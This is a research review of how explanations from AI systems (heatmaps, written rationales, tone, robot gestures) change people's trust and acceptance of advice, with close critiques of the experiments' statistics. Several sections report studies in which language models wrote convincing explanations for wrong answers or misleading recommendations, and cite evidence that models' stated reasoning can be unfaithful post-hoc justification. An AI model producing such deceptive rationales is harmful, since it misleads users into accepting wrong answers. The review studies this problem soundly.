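Maehigashi and colleagues mainly studied trust in their experiment on delegating to an AI and accepting its answers. Participants judged either whether a body shape was obese or, in a harder task, whether a person's face looked drowsy. The researchers trained two AI models for each task, removing the backgrounds from one model's training images because models trained with the backgrounds tended to pick up on irrelevant details. This gave one set of heatmaps that people could interpret fairly well and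 one that they found harder to interpret.

In the first experiment, 129 people rated from 1 to 5 how well they could interpret the AI's judgement from each map. The second experiment used the 50 best maps from the better set and the 50 worst from the other, and the analysis covered 209 people. Each person worked through 50 images with good maps, poor maps or no maps. Some also saw a sentence about the AI's purpose, such as obesity screening for healthcare counselling. After every ten images, participants rated how well certain words fitted the AI. Words such as "reliable" and "competent" measured cognitive trust, while "secure", "comfortable" and "content" measured emotional trust.

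In the drowsiness task, showing a heatmap lowered trust, and more interpretable heatmaps raised it. These effects held for both cognitive and emotional trust among people who accepted or rejected the AI's answers, but only for emotional trust among people who chose whether to delegate. The paper's results section places the effects on delegation in the obesity task, but its discussion and conclusion place them in the drowsiness task. The sentence about the AI's purpose raised cognitive trust when people were deciding whether to accept answers about obesity, but lowered it when they were deciding whether to delegate judgements about drowsiness.

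The claim that showing a heatmap lowered trust needs care. The statistical model had one term for whether a map appeared and another for its interpretability, with "no map" counted as zero. The change in trust from adding a map is therefore

change in trust = −*d* + *r* × interpretability score

where *d* is the drop from showing any map and *r* is the gain for each point of interpretability. The drop on its own describes a map with a score of zero, but the lowest possible rating was 1. A poor map probably did lower trust, while a good enough one could have made up the loss or more. The model is also partly exploratory, since the researchers' original version didn't fit the data and they revised it.

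The extra trust was probably not deserved. In the first experiment, people were more accurate than the AI in both tasks, whichever maps they saw. The second experiment used different people but the same images, so participants who accepted everything the AI said would probably have done worse than if they had judged the images themselves.

Interpretable maps raised trust even after the analysis accounted for the AI's accuracy, so the extra trust didn't reflect how often the AI was right on these images. The best defence of it is that a model that relies on the face may work better on new photos than one that relies on the background. That would be a reason to prefer one AI over the other, but not to prefer either over one's own judgement.

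The experiment also doesn't show that trust led people to accept more wrong answers. The analysis pooled right and wrong answers, and in the drowsiness task people with more cognitive trust delegated less and accepted fewer answers. Maehigashi and colleagues suggest this may be because they had told participants that the AI would learn from their answers, so people who thought well of it wanted to teach it. However, Müller reports that in 2023 work from the same group, well-placed, interpretable maps led people to agree with the AI whether or not it was right.

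Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada (2024), in *Experimental Investigation of Explanation Presentation for Visual Tasks with XAI*, went on to study how much explanation to show. The AI's answer alone raised both trust and performance in a simple task, while in a complex task the answer together with an interpretable heatmap did so. This fits the idea that people look to a heatmap for justification mainly when they can't easily judge the answer themselves. People could still accept more wrong answers even if their overall performance improved, as happened in the worked example.

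A different kind of heatmap appears in air traffic control. Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, tested 11 experienced controllers and 10 students on software that suggests how to keep aircraft apart. The software tries many routes and recommends one. Its heatmap colours the safe routes green and the unsafe ones red, so it shows the alternatives the software considered, not the parts of an image that affected a score. A controller can use it to see why the software didn't suggest turning left, which a Grad-CAM map can't show.

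Brain recordings indicated a lower mental workload with the heatmap. People also said they were more willing to use the software with it, though this difference was barely significant (p = 0.048). They didn't expect the heatmap to improve their work more than the plain display would. In interviews, the experienced controllers preferred the plain display and worried that the heatmap would clutter the screen. Some controllers, especially students, said they began to doubt their own solutions when the software proposed something else. Such doubt can lead people to accept bad advice, but interview comments can't show how often that would happen.

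### Clinicians

Clinicians tend to like heatmaps more than the accuracy results justify. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 97 participants from several specialties rated Grad-CAM highly for trust and ease of understanding. In another study from the review, 35 neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI's answer and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. When an explanation led them to change a decision, the change was for the worse 31% of the time, so the small overall gain included new mistakes as well as corrections.

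Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, gave 94 radiographers and radiography students X-rays of arms and hands. Participants first gave their own opinion, then saw a Grad-CAM map, and later the AI's diagnosis with its confidence. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. Its feedback improved accuracy except when the AI was wrong and, among students, when the patient actually had an injury or disease. Müller found the same pattern for tasks in which people judge the image. Participants' trust fell during the study, which is reasonable given how often the AI was wrong.

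Dermatologists benefited more from a more detailed explanation. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images of moles and melanomas with an AI's answer, then later diagnosed the same images with an explanation as well. The explanation highlighted regions of the skin and named the features that dermatologists look for there. Average accuracy, giving melanomas and harmless moles equal weight, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

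The dermatologists agreed with the AI only slightly more often with explanations (87% of cases) than without them (86%). Eye-tracking showed that they looked at more points on the screen when they disagreed with the AI, with or without an explanation. Everyone saw the explanations second, so some of the improvement could come from seeing the images again. The highlighted regions also came with text, so separating their effects requires a direct comparison, such as one between heatmaps and written reasons on chest X-rays. The same problem arises when a robot points at a heatmap.

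Individual clinicians can differ from one another far more than these averages do. In *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025), three radiologists read chest X-rays with an AI's findings on display. Two accepted 8% of its false alarms, while the third accepted 67%. When the AI missed an abnormality, the first two agreed with it in 33% and 42% of cases and the third in 75%, though they might have missed some of these abnormalities without the AI. A false alarm gives a radiologist a place to check, but a heatmap of the AI's findings is blank when the AI wrongly finds nothing.

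Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested explanations without heatmaps in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*. Their 56 participants, all with clinical training, decided whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. Half could open a card describing which region to check and what to look for, such as a blunted angle at the base of the lung. When the AI was wrong, people with access to the cards looked back and forth between its answer and the X-ray more often, and spent longer on the X-ray. In an exploratory analysis, they also appeared less likely to accept a wrong answer without checking it.

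## Do written reasons make wrong answers more convincing?

Written reasons can make people more likely to accept wrong answers. In a direct comparison on chest X-rays, they did so more than heatmaps did. The effect seems to depend on whether the reader can check the answer. Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks because the experimenters measured only how much people said they trusted or believed the AI.

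### Text and heatmaps on the same X-rays

In *Fool Me Once*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) gave 85 doctors and medical students 80 chest X-rays each. The participants had some training in reading X-rays, but none was a specialist radiologist. For each X-ray, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant judged whether it was not present, maybe present or definitely present. The AI was right 70% of the time.

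Participants saw 20 X-rays with no explanation, 20 with a Grad-CAM heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. They believed they were working with four different AIs, but the same image classifier made every suggestion. The written explanations came from a model trained on radiology reports, so they named the location and size of abnormalities and sounded about as certain as a radiologist.

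Across all the X-rays, accuracy was about the same in the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with a heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. Overall, they agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when it gave a written explanation, compared with 63.8% for the other explanations.

By a rough estimate from these figures, discrimination (the gap between acceptance of correct and wrong advice) was four or five points lower with text than with the other explanations. Text raised acceptance of wrong advice by about 7 points, and 30% of the advice was wrong. For overall acceptance to rise by 3.5 points, acceptance of correct advice must have risen by only about 2 points (0.7 × 2.1 + 0.3 × 6.75 ≈ 3.5).

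The finding is somewhat uncertain. Each condition included only about 510 decisions on wrong advice, six from each participant. Kayser and colleagues also made many comparisons, and some effects were no longer significant after they corrected for that. On wrong advice, the main results show a clear difference between text and no explanation only where the text was comparatively accurate about the X-ray. There, people agreed with the AI 10.1 points more often than without an explanation.

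On average, participants still ranked the AI with written explanations first and the AI with heatmaps last, below the one that gave no explanation. They thought the heatmap AI was 17% less accurate than the text AI, although both were equally accurate. Kayser and colleagues suggest that people trust language too much because it is assertive or human-like, but the experiment didn't vary either quality separately.

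### Why an accurate explanation can mislead

Three radiologists rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained. When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, they judged how well the explanation picked out features that would be relevant to that diagnosis. Kayser and colleagues split the explanations at the midpoint of the ratings and separated right diagnoses from wrong ones, which gives four cases.

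| | Less accurate explanation | More accurate explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | **Revealing:** mistakes in the explanation help expose the wrong diagnosis | **Misleading:** true details lend support to the wrong diagnosis |
| AI right | **Confusing:** mistakes in the explanation cast doubt on a correct diagnosis | **Convincing:** true details support a correct diagnosis |

An accurate explanation can support a wrong diagnosis because the same feature can fit several diagnoses. Cloudy areas at the base of both lungs, for instance, may mean pneumonia or atelectasis, in which part of a lung has collapsed. Suppose the patient has atelectasis, but the AI suggests pneumonia and its explanation points out the cloudy areas. A doctor who checks will find them where the explanation says they are, but finding them doesn't rule out atelectasis.

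It still makes sense to trust an AI more when its explanations are accurate, because the radiologists found much less correct information in explanations of wrong diagnoses. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time and gives an accurate explanation for 60% of its right answers and 25% of its wrong ones. When its explanation is accurate, the AI is right in 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.075), or 85%, of cases. If the AI were a better writer and also found true things to say in support of 60% of its wrong answers, it would be right in only 70% of the cases where its explanation was accurate, so the explanation's accuracy would no longer help readers judge the answer.

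Heatmaps and text had different effects in these four cases. Participants' accuracy fell by 4.9 points when the accuracy of the heatmap did not match that of the advice. When participants correctly rejected the AI's suggestion, they found heatmaps more useful the less accurate they were, presumably because they noticed a patch in an odd place and became suspicious. They showed no such pattern with text. They were also more willing to agree with a correct diagnosis when a poor explanation came as text than when it came as a heatmap or as both. Text seems to have raised agreement whether or not its content was good.

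Combining text with a heatmap worked best when the explanation matched the advice (the revealing and convincing cases). Participants were then 6.3 points more accurate than with no explanation and 7.1 points more accurate than with text alone, and the benefit remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. One plausible reason is that the text describes what to look for and the heatmap shows where, so readers can check both against each other and the X-ray.

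### Recommendations about proposals

Written reasons also made people more likely to follow AI advice in a task where nobody could look up the right answer. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2024) ran a field experiment with MIT Solve, which supports new ideas for tackling social problems. Seventy-two experts and 156 community screeners judged early-stage proposals. Some worked alone, some saw a recommendation from GPT-4, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

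*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, a further paper by the researchers, reports the results from 3,002 decisions. Both groups with AI made better decisions than people working alone. Evaluators who saw rationales followed the AI more often than those who saw only its recommendations, but their decisions were no better. They followed it more when the rationale was persuasive and when it was consistent across the judging criteria. Lane and colleagues also found some evidence that rationales led people to reject more of the unconventional proposals with high potential.

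Press accounts of the research make stronger claims than the paper does. According to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, AI systems that explain their recommendations may lead to worse decisions than systems that only make recommendations. APH Networks' *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently*, which reposts a Computerworld story, adds that reviewers were more inclined to defer to an incorrect AI decision when it came with a reason. Both claims could be consistent with the paper's result if reviewers also deferred more to correct recommendations, roughly offsetting the added deference to incorrect ones. But the paper supports only the weaker claim that the rationales brought no improvement.

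"Incorrect" also means something different here than it does for an X-ray, because the press accounts compare the AI's decisions with those of a panel of human experts. Experts can misjudge young projects too, especially unusual ones.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested whether more persuasive explanations help people make decisions. Narrative explanations made people rely somewhat more on an AI's predictions, but no matter how persuasive the narratives were, people were about as accurate as with the predictions alone. There were early signs that the more persuasive narratives made decisions worse.

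Written explanations can also help people judge more accurately. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. They were right 63.8% of the time when they saw explanations from a model trained on records of human decisions. Five other kinds of explanation helped them recognise human writing, but none lifted their accuracy on AI-written texts above 50%. The gain largely disappeared when the researchers instead trained the model on decisions simulated by another AI, which could already spot AI-written text well without the help that people need.

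### Explanations written for wrong answers

In the experiments above, the wrong answers were ordinary mistakes. Other researchers have deliberately paired wrong answers with supporting text.

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 589 people rated news headlines from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"). After each rating, an AI told them whether the headline was true or false, and they could revise their answer. One group saw only this verdict, while another also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early large language model. Some verdicts were correct, and others were reversed, so that true headlines were called false and false ones true. The table gives the estimated effects of the reversed verdicts on people's ratings.

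| | False headline that the AI called true | True headline that the AI called false |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further change when a reason came with it | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The reasons made the AI's false verdicts more convincing, but the verdicts without reasons account for about 70% of the total change in each column.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They had not planned this comparison, and it doesn't show that the deceptive explanations were more persuasive. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4.5 can move up only half a point when an honest AI agrees, but can move down 3.5 points when a deceptive one disagrees. If most people started roughly right, deceptive explanations would produce larger changes even if they were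 only as persuasive as honest ones.

People paid some attention to the logic. Some reasons wouldn't support the AI's verdict even if they were true, and people believed false headlines 0.35 points less with these reasons than with logical ones. This is evidence against the idea, made popular by research on placebic explanations, that any reason will persuade people. The evidence is mixed, though, because illogical reasons seemed to deceive people more when the AI called true headlines false. That difference could be due to chance.

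A high score on a test of careful thinking did not reliably protect people from the deceptive explanations. People who called themselves knowledgeable about a topic were more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. But they rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so a convincing explanation may have made them feel better informed. The experiment measured people's beliefs but did not ask them to make decisions based on those beliefs.

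Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, measured only trust. They showed 205 people 40 exam-style questions on subjects from medicine to law, each with an AI's answer and explanation. Ten answers were right and came with an honest explanation. The other 30 were wrong and came with an explanation designed to make them credible. After each question, participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what they had based it on. Fan and colleagues define a "trust miscalibration gap":

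gap = average trust in wrong answers with persuasive explanations − average trust in right answers with honest explanations

A gap near zero means people trusted wrong answers about as much as right ones. In the paper's best-known result, trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a gap of −0.06.

That result covers only the cases, about 65%, in which people said they had based their trust on the explanation. When they said they had relied on their own knowledge, trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Across all cases, people trusted right answers about 0.37 points more. Looking only at people who said they relied on the explanation also biases the comparison, because someone who recognises a wrong answer will probably say they used their own knowledge, which excludes them from the group that Fan and colleagues call easily manipulated.

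How much people trusted wrong answers depended on the question. They trusted wrong answers much less than right ones on easy questions (3.69 against 4.98), but slightly more on hard ones. They also trusted wrong answers more in biology and medicine (5.10 against 4.76), while in mathematics and logic the wrong answers scored a full point lower. Presumably, people could work through a logical argument themselves but couldn't check a medical claim. Explanations that sounded like a sober expert generally kept more trust than flattering or emotional ones.

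Fan and colleagues describe their ratings as a measure of behaviour, but participants never had to accept or reject an answer. No group saw the wrong answers without explanations, so the experiment can't show how much of people's trust came from the explanations.

By contrast, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable AI*, recorded what people chose. Fifty participants saw maps with several routes, each marked with its travel time, and picked one. An AI agent then recommended a route, typically one that was longer than necessary, and they chose again. The researchers had in mind a shopkeeper who pays to have a navigation system send drivers past the shop.

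| How the agent presented its recommendation | Times people changed their choice |
|---|---|
| A long text that was true but told them nothing useful, or a comparison with worse routes only | More than 43% for each |
| Flattery | 18% |
| General formulas about travel time | 15% |
| No explanation, with the routes ranked by speed in a table | 10.7% |

Forty-four of the 50 participants changed their choice at least once. At the end, 44 also chose to have one of the agents installed in their car, and most of them picked one of the two that had changed people's minds most often.

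These results show that text can lead people to abandon their first choice even when the relevant facts are on the screen. They don't isolate the effect of the text, because the agent without an explanation also showed the travel times in a table, which made its bad recommendation easier to spot. A longer route isn't always a mistake, since a driver may care about more than time. But the agents gave no real information about anything else, so participants had little reason to switch.

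Maehigashi and Yamada found that longer explanations can make people accept more route recommendations. Masters and colleagues' result with long text fits that finding, and it shows that the extra words don't have to contain useful reasons to have this effect.

### Tone, selection and detail

A designer can change the wording of an explanation without changing the recommendation. *Do Expressions Change Decisions* (Okoso, Yang and Baba, 2025) tested the effect of tone in three online experiments. Participants rated how much they wanted to see a film, how much they agreed with one side of a controversial question, or how likely a defendant was to commit another crime. They read AI explanations in a neutral tone first, and later read others in a different tone, such as formal, authoritative, humorous or romantic.

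Tone affected people's answers to the controversial questions whatever their age, gender or personality. On questions about films and defendants, its effect depended on the reader, and older people were more influenced than younger ones.

Participants rated the film, the claim or the defendant, and these ratings are closer to decisions than ratings of trust are. But there is no correct answer to how much someone should want to see a film, and no settled answer to a controversial question, so for those two tasks the experiments can show that tone changed people's ratings but not that it led them into error. Everyone also read the neutral explanations first, so practice or tiredness could account for part of any change.

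What an explanation leaves out can matter as well. In *Humans in XAI* (2024), 742 people chose between safer and riskier lotteries for real money. A cartoon robot head called Floka then advised them on the level of risk that suited them, based on a questionnaire they had filled in. There were five versions:

- The transparent version listed every questionnaire answer that had gone into the advice and how it had counted.
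- The guided version picked out three arguments and put them in plain sentences.
- The emotional version told people that their current mood might be distorting their choice.
- The authoritarian version gave no reason and declared, "Another decision is inappropriate!"
- The last version said only that the advice came from the person's profile.

People relied on the advice more when it came with a guided explanation than with a transparent one. In some comparisons, they also relied on it more with no explanation than with a fully transparent one. Explanations that increased reliance did not necessarily increase trust.

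The guided version was easier to read but selective. Its third argument depended on which way the person had departed from the advice, so it served as a case for changing their mind. The researchers treated the advice as each person's best choice because it matched their questionnaire score, but someone who ignored it may have known their own risk preferences better than eleven questions could measure. Nobody tested what would happen if Floka gave bad advice in the same guided style.

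*The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) compared short and long explanations for judgements of news items' political leaning, on which readers often disagree. Each of 124 participants labelled three news items as left, centre or right. They then saw a label from GPT-4o with either one sentence of explanation or three bullet points, and labelled the item again.

The odds that people changed their label were about three times higher with the detailed version. Agreement with the AI rose from 63.4% to 68.3% in the brief group, and from 59.1% to 75.3% in the detailed group. People also became more confident, whether or not the AI's label matched the publisher's known leaning. The two matched only about half the time.

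Length may not be the only cause. The model wrote the two versions separately, and for 8 of the 60 items it gave them different labels. The group that saw detailed explanations also started out less confident, which could have made its members more willing to change their answers. Some of the rise in confidence may have come from rereading, since everyone read each item a second time and nobody did so without AI help.

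### Where the stated reasons come from

People naturally read a written reason as an account of how the AI reached its answer. In several of these experiments it can't have been one, because the language model wrote fluent reasons for answers it hadn't produced. Danry and colleagues had GPT-3 complete both "This is true because" and "This is false because" for the same headline, and it produced a usable argument each time. Fan and colleagues told a newer model, Llama 3.3, which answer to defend. In Kayser and colleagues' system, the classifier settled on a finding, and another part of the model then wrote a text to go with it.

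Models can write convincing reasons for wrong answers without being asked to. Fan and colleagues cite a 2025 paper, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, in which Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one thing is larger than another and then whether it is smaller. Models sometimes said yes to both, writing coherent step-by-step reasoning before each answer. In those cases, at least one of the two arguments justified an answer that the model had reached in some other way.

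Written reasoning can also help produce the answer, however. Wang and colleagues think the longer reasoning behind the detailed explanations may be why the model changed its label on those 8 items. If so, a reader could learn something from that reasoning about how the model reached its answer. But the finished text doesn't show whether the reasoning helped produce the answer or was added afterward.

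## Do people follow advice more when a robot gives it or points to the evidence?

In one small experiment, people followed a humanoid robot's suggestions more often than a computer's, but only when the suggestions came with a particular kind of explanation. The two groups lived in different countries, so the robot may not fully explain the difference. Pointing can help people find what an explanation refers to, but there is little evidence that gestures help them judge whether the advice is right.

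An experiment can support one of these three claims without supporting the others: that people comply more with an adviser that has a body, that they accept more of its wrong advice, and that gestures add information. For example, if a robot gives only good advice, the experiment can measure the robot's effect on acceptance of correct advice (*a*) but not on acceptance of wrong advice (*b*).

### Pointing at the evidence

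A heatmap on an X-ray may have several coloured patches, and a robot can show the viewer which one to check by pointing at it. If there is only one patch, pointing adds no information. It could still affect whether people accept the AI's advice, by drawing attention or making the answer seem more certain. But like the heatmap, pointing shows only where to look, not how the AI interpreted the marked area.

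Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada studied this combination of a pointing robot and a heatmap in *Empirical investigation of how robot's pointing gesture influences trust in and acceptance* (2023). They studied acceptance of AI suggestions with heatmaps and pointing again in *Experimental investigation of human acceptance of AI suggestions* (2023). *Dynamic Explanation Emphasis in Human-XAI Interaction with Communication Robot* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2024), which presents a robot that chooses what to emphasise, cites both experiments among work showing that explanations can fail or backfire. Fukuchi and Yamada attribute such failures to the content of the explanation, the state of the task and the user's state of mind. They are describing several studies together and don't single out pointing as the cause, but their comment is a reason not to assume that adding pointing to a heatmap improves it.

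Pointing also has to be accurate to be useful. *ProjecTA* (2026) describes a semi-humanoid teaching assistant that leads guided tours and projects images onto the equipment it is explaining. Participants compared it with a version that gestured and used a screen. One said the screen version sometimes "pointed not exactly at the content". Two others found the pointing imprecise and focused on the projection. Another said a projected halo and a brief pointing movement together made it clear which object the robot meant.

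In that last case, the halo marked the exact place and the arm led people's eyes to it. On an X-ray, the heatmap would already mark the place, so a robot's arm could mainly help by guiding people's eyes there. These comments are about how easily people could find an object on a tour, where they didn't have to accept or reject a judgement from the robot.

Directing where people look could still affect their decisions. *The Effect of an Avatar on Gaze Guidance* (2025) describes an avatar's pointing as a powerful way to steer where people look in virtual reality. If so, pointing probably shares the weakness Müller found in heatmaps, and a robot with a wrong answer would lead a doctor to look in the wrong place.

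### Gestures that illustrate speech

Robrecht, Voss and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Representational Gestures into Automatically Generated Embodied Explanations*, tested gestures that go with spoken explanations. An on-screen character explained the board game Quarto! in four versions, with 50 people in each group:

- In the plain version, the character kept its arms at its sides and moved them slightly.
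- In the beat version, it moved its hands to the rhythm of its speech, with no meaning in the movements themselves.
- In the iconic version, it made gestures that depicted what it was describing.
- In the mixed version, it made both kinds of gesture.

The researchers placed every iconic gesture by hand to match the speech, because badly matched gestures had spoiled interactions in earlier studies. Participants then answered 24 true-or-false questions about the rules and eight harder questions about the best action in a given game position. The researchers expected the mixed version to produce the best understanding and the most favourable ratings, but it did neither.

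| What the researchers measured | Significant differences between versions |
|---|---|
| Recall of the rules | None |
| Choosing the best action in a game | Worse with iconic gestures than with none |
| Overall understanding | Worse with iconic gestures than with none |
| Trust | Higher with beat gestures than with iconic ones |
| Likeability | Lower with both kinds of gesture than with none |
| Engagement | Higher with beat or iconic gestures than with none |
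| Willingness to use the character again | Higher with iconic gestures than with none |

The ratings are weak evidence. Participants rated the character on 16 qualities, and the four versions make six pairs, so there were up to 96 comparisons. Five were significant, about as many as chance alone would produce. The result for engagement with beat gestures is the most convincing, since a difference that large would rarely occur by chance (p = 0.004).

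The results on understanding are a little stronger, but the two significant differences amount to one finding because overall understanding includes the harder questions. The experiment provides no evidence that iconic gestures help people understand an explanation, and suggests that they may make it harder to understand.

Robrecht and colleagues suggest that the gestures overloaded people, who were already trying to learn a complicated game in a short time. That would explain why the harm appeared in the harder questions but not in simple recall, and why beat gestures, which have no meaning to interpret, did no harm.

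All the iconic gestures repeated something the character was also saying. Pointing can add information that the words leave out, such as which of two patches the speaker means. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that gestures inform people when speech alone would be ambiguous.

People who saw the character with its arms at its sides understood the game better than people who had used an earlier version of the system, which had no body and gave its explanations as text. This was true even when the text had adapted to the reader. The researchers acknowledge that better explanations, rather than the body, could account for the gain, because they had also improved the system so that it could combine several facts in one sentence.

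None of these participants had to accept or reject advice. Research on trust in on-screen characters has the same gap. For example, *Let me explain!* (Weitz, Schiller and colleagues, 2020) added virtual agents to the explanations of a simple speech-recognition system and measured how much people trusted it.

### The same adviser as a robot and as a computer

In *Let people fail!*, Matarese, Rea and colleagues (2024) recorded the choices people made while running a simulated nuclear power plant. Participants had 30 minutes to work out how to run it, and weren't told that the goals were to produce as much energy as possible and keep the plant stable. Twenty-two people could consult a talking computer, another 22 could consult iCub, a humanoid robot that looks like a child and sat beside them, and 11 worked alone.

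At each step, participants chose one of 12 actions, such as adding water to the steam generator. They could then ask the agent what it would do and, after that, why. The computer and the robot both answered aloud and gave advice only when asked. Participants then kept or changed their original choice.

The agent chose its actions with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the plant's readings that ends in an action. It could give the result of any test along the way as a reason, such as the water level being 25 or lower. The researchers compared two ways of choosing which test to mention. Classical explanations used the most important test that the agent hadn't already mentioned. Adaptive explanations used the test that separated the agent's action from the one the participant was expected to take.

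Suppose the tree first checks the core temperature and then the water level. The temperature is high, so both the agent's action, adding water, and the participant's action make sense. The tree recommends adding water if the level is low and the participant's action if it isn't. A classical explanation might give the temperature as the reason, which is true but fits either action. An adaptive explanation would give the water level, which determines which one the tree recommends.

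People followed the robot and the computer at similar rates when they asked only what it would do. When they also asked why and heard an adaptive explanation, they switched to the robot's action on 65% of steps and to the computer's on 47%. With classical explanations, the difference between the robot and the computer was not significant.

This is the most direct evidence here that a robot's body raises compliance, but it is fragile. If the researchers split each group evenly between the two kinds of explanation, the comparison involves only 22 people, and the true gap could be from about 1 to 35 percentage points. It was also one of several comparisons, and the paper reports no correction for multiple comparisons.

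The percentages also may not measure persuasion alone. They appear to include every step on which people asked why, even when the participant and the agent had already chosen the same action. Suppose people in both groups switch to the agent's choice in 80% of disagreements. If they initially agree with the computer on 40% of steps, they switch on 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of all steps. If they initially agree with the robot on only 20%, they switch on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. That would produce almost exactly the reported gap, even though the robot was no more persuasive. Schemmer and colleagues' ratios avoid this problem by counting only cases of initial disagreement.

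Initial agreement could easily have differed, because the computer group took part in Paderborn, Germany, and the robot group in Genoa, Italy. Matarese and colleagues noticed that the German participants seemed to know slightly more about nuclear power, perhaps because Germany had used it more recently. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.078), and the two groups performed about equally well. But people who know more may choose the expert's action without help, and so have less to change. People in the two countries could also feel differently about robots or about following advice.

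If the robot did cause the gap, its voice and gestures are unlikely reasons, because the computer also talked and iCub hardly moved. But iCub also made eye contact, showed positive facial expressions and was physically present. The experiment can't separate the effects of these three features, so "having a body" here means all of them together.

The extra compliance may have helped people, because the agent was an expert. Participants who took more of iCub's suggestions damaged the plant less often, but the researchers found no such correlation for the computer. The experiment included no deliberately bad advice, so it can't show whether people would have followed the robot when it was wrong.

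### Why people working alone learned more

Matarese and colleagues expected people with an agent to learn more than people without one. After 30 minutes of practice, everyone ran the plant for another 10 minutes and then took a test. The 11 people who worked alone scored significantly higher than three of the four groups with an agent. The exception was the group that heard classical explanations from the robot, although the paper's discussion names a different group.

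The advantage came from questions that described a state of the plant and asked about the causes or effects of an action. People who had worked alone seem to have understood the plant's rules better, but they didn't run it noticeably better in the final 10 minutes.

People without an agent also took more actions during training, produced more energy and damaged the plant more often. Matarese and colleagues read the damage as a sign of exploration, since people who damage the plant learn what causes damage. People with an agent mostly switched to its suggestions when they asked for them, which kept the plant running but gave them fewer chances to see the effects of bad choices. The researchers also speculate that people didn't want to make mistakes in front of an expert.

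Part of the gap may have a simpler explanation. Everyone had the same 30 minutes, and people with an agent spent some of it asking questions and listening to the answers. This can't explain the whole gap, because they were also slower on steps where they asked nothing. The researchers acknowledge that a fixed number of steps might have given a different result.

The computer groups and one of the robot groups did worse, so the disadvantage seems to come from having an expert on hand rather than from its body. This still matters for whether people would catch a robot's mistakes, because people with an agent did worst on questions about what would happen to the plant after a given action, and they would need to know this to recognise a bad suggestion.

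Useful explanations helped Shymanski and colleagues' participants learn, but the participants read them after each practice case. At the power plant, people could get the answer before choosing, so they could skip working it out themselves.

### Explanations from games played together

What a robot uses as an example can matter more than how well the example fits. In *Ex(plainable) Machina*, Matarese, Cocchella and colleagues (2023) had people team up with the robot iCub to play Connect 4 against a computer. Players take turns dropping discs into a seven-column grid, and the first to line up four wins.

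In an experiment described in Matarese's doctoral thesis, *XAI in HRI* (2023), 22 people first played ten games against a computer without advice, while the robot iCub watched and commented on the results. In the next five games, they picked a column, heard whether iCub agreed, and then made the final decision. In the last phase, iCub also explained itself whenever it disagreed. The researchers had set the computer's strength so that their colleagues won about half their games in a trial run. The program behind iCub's suggestions won about 90% of its games against the computer.

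The explanations were counterfactual, meaning they showed a situation in which iCub would have made the participant's choice. For example, if a participant picked column 6 and iCub preferred column 4, a small window showed a different board on which iCub would have played column 6. The system searched a collection of boards for the one most similar to the current game. The participant had to compare the two boards and work out which difference mattered.

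For 11 participants, it searched more than 11,000 boards from games between the two programs. For the other 11, it searched only boards from the participant's own earlier games, about 198 on average. The examples looked alike on the screen, and nobody told participants that there were two kinds. The standard examples were usually closer matches because they came from the larger set, while the shared examples were more familiar because they came from the participant's own games.

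The familiar examples significantly increased how often people gave up their own choice for iCub's, while the standard ones didn't. The two groups still won about the same number of games. Matarese and colleagues later summed up the result by saying that explanations drawn from common ground can influence people more than accurate ones.

The familiar examples may be more useful than that suggests. Someone who remembers a board may also remember how the game went, which could make a less similar example easier to learn from. People who saw examples from their own games became more likely to pick iCub's move before the robot had said anything, while people who saw the standard examples did not. This could be a sign of learning, but Matarese, Cocchella and colleagues found in *Natural Born Explainees* that people's play also grew closer to iCub's simply with time spent playing together.

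The familiar boards were also unusual because the system saved only positions where the participant's move differed from the one iCub would have made. Each example therefore reminded participants that they had chosen differently from a player that usually wins, and that alone might have made them defer to iCub.

The experiment also provides some evidence about pointing, though the researchers didn't set out to test it. In the explanation phase, iCub pointed at the window with the example for both groups. In the group that saw standard examples, the explanation and pointing together did not significantly increase how often people followed the robot. So pointing had no large effect of its own, unless the standard examples put people off enough to cancel it. But the group had only 11 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The robot also pointed at the explanation,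 not at the column it recommended.

Weaker players followed iCub more than stronger ones did. This was sensible, because someone who wins half their games alone has more to gain from an adviser that wins 90% than a strong player does. Matarese and colleagues see a potential danger for non-experts, and there would be one if the robot played poorly. Players with iCub's advice did better than people playing alone, but significantly worse than the program did by itself. If people should always follow an AI that is better than they are, these players followed iCub too little.

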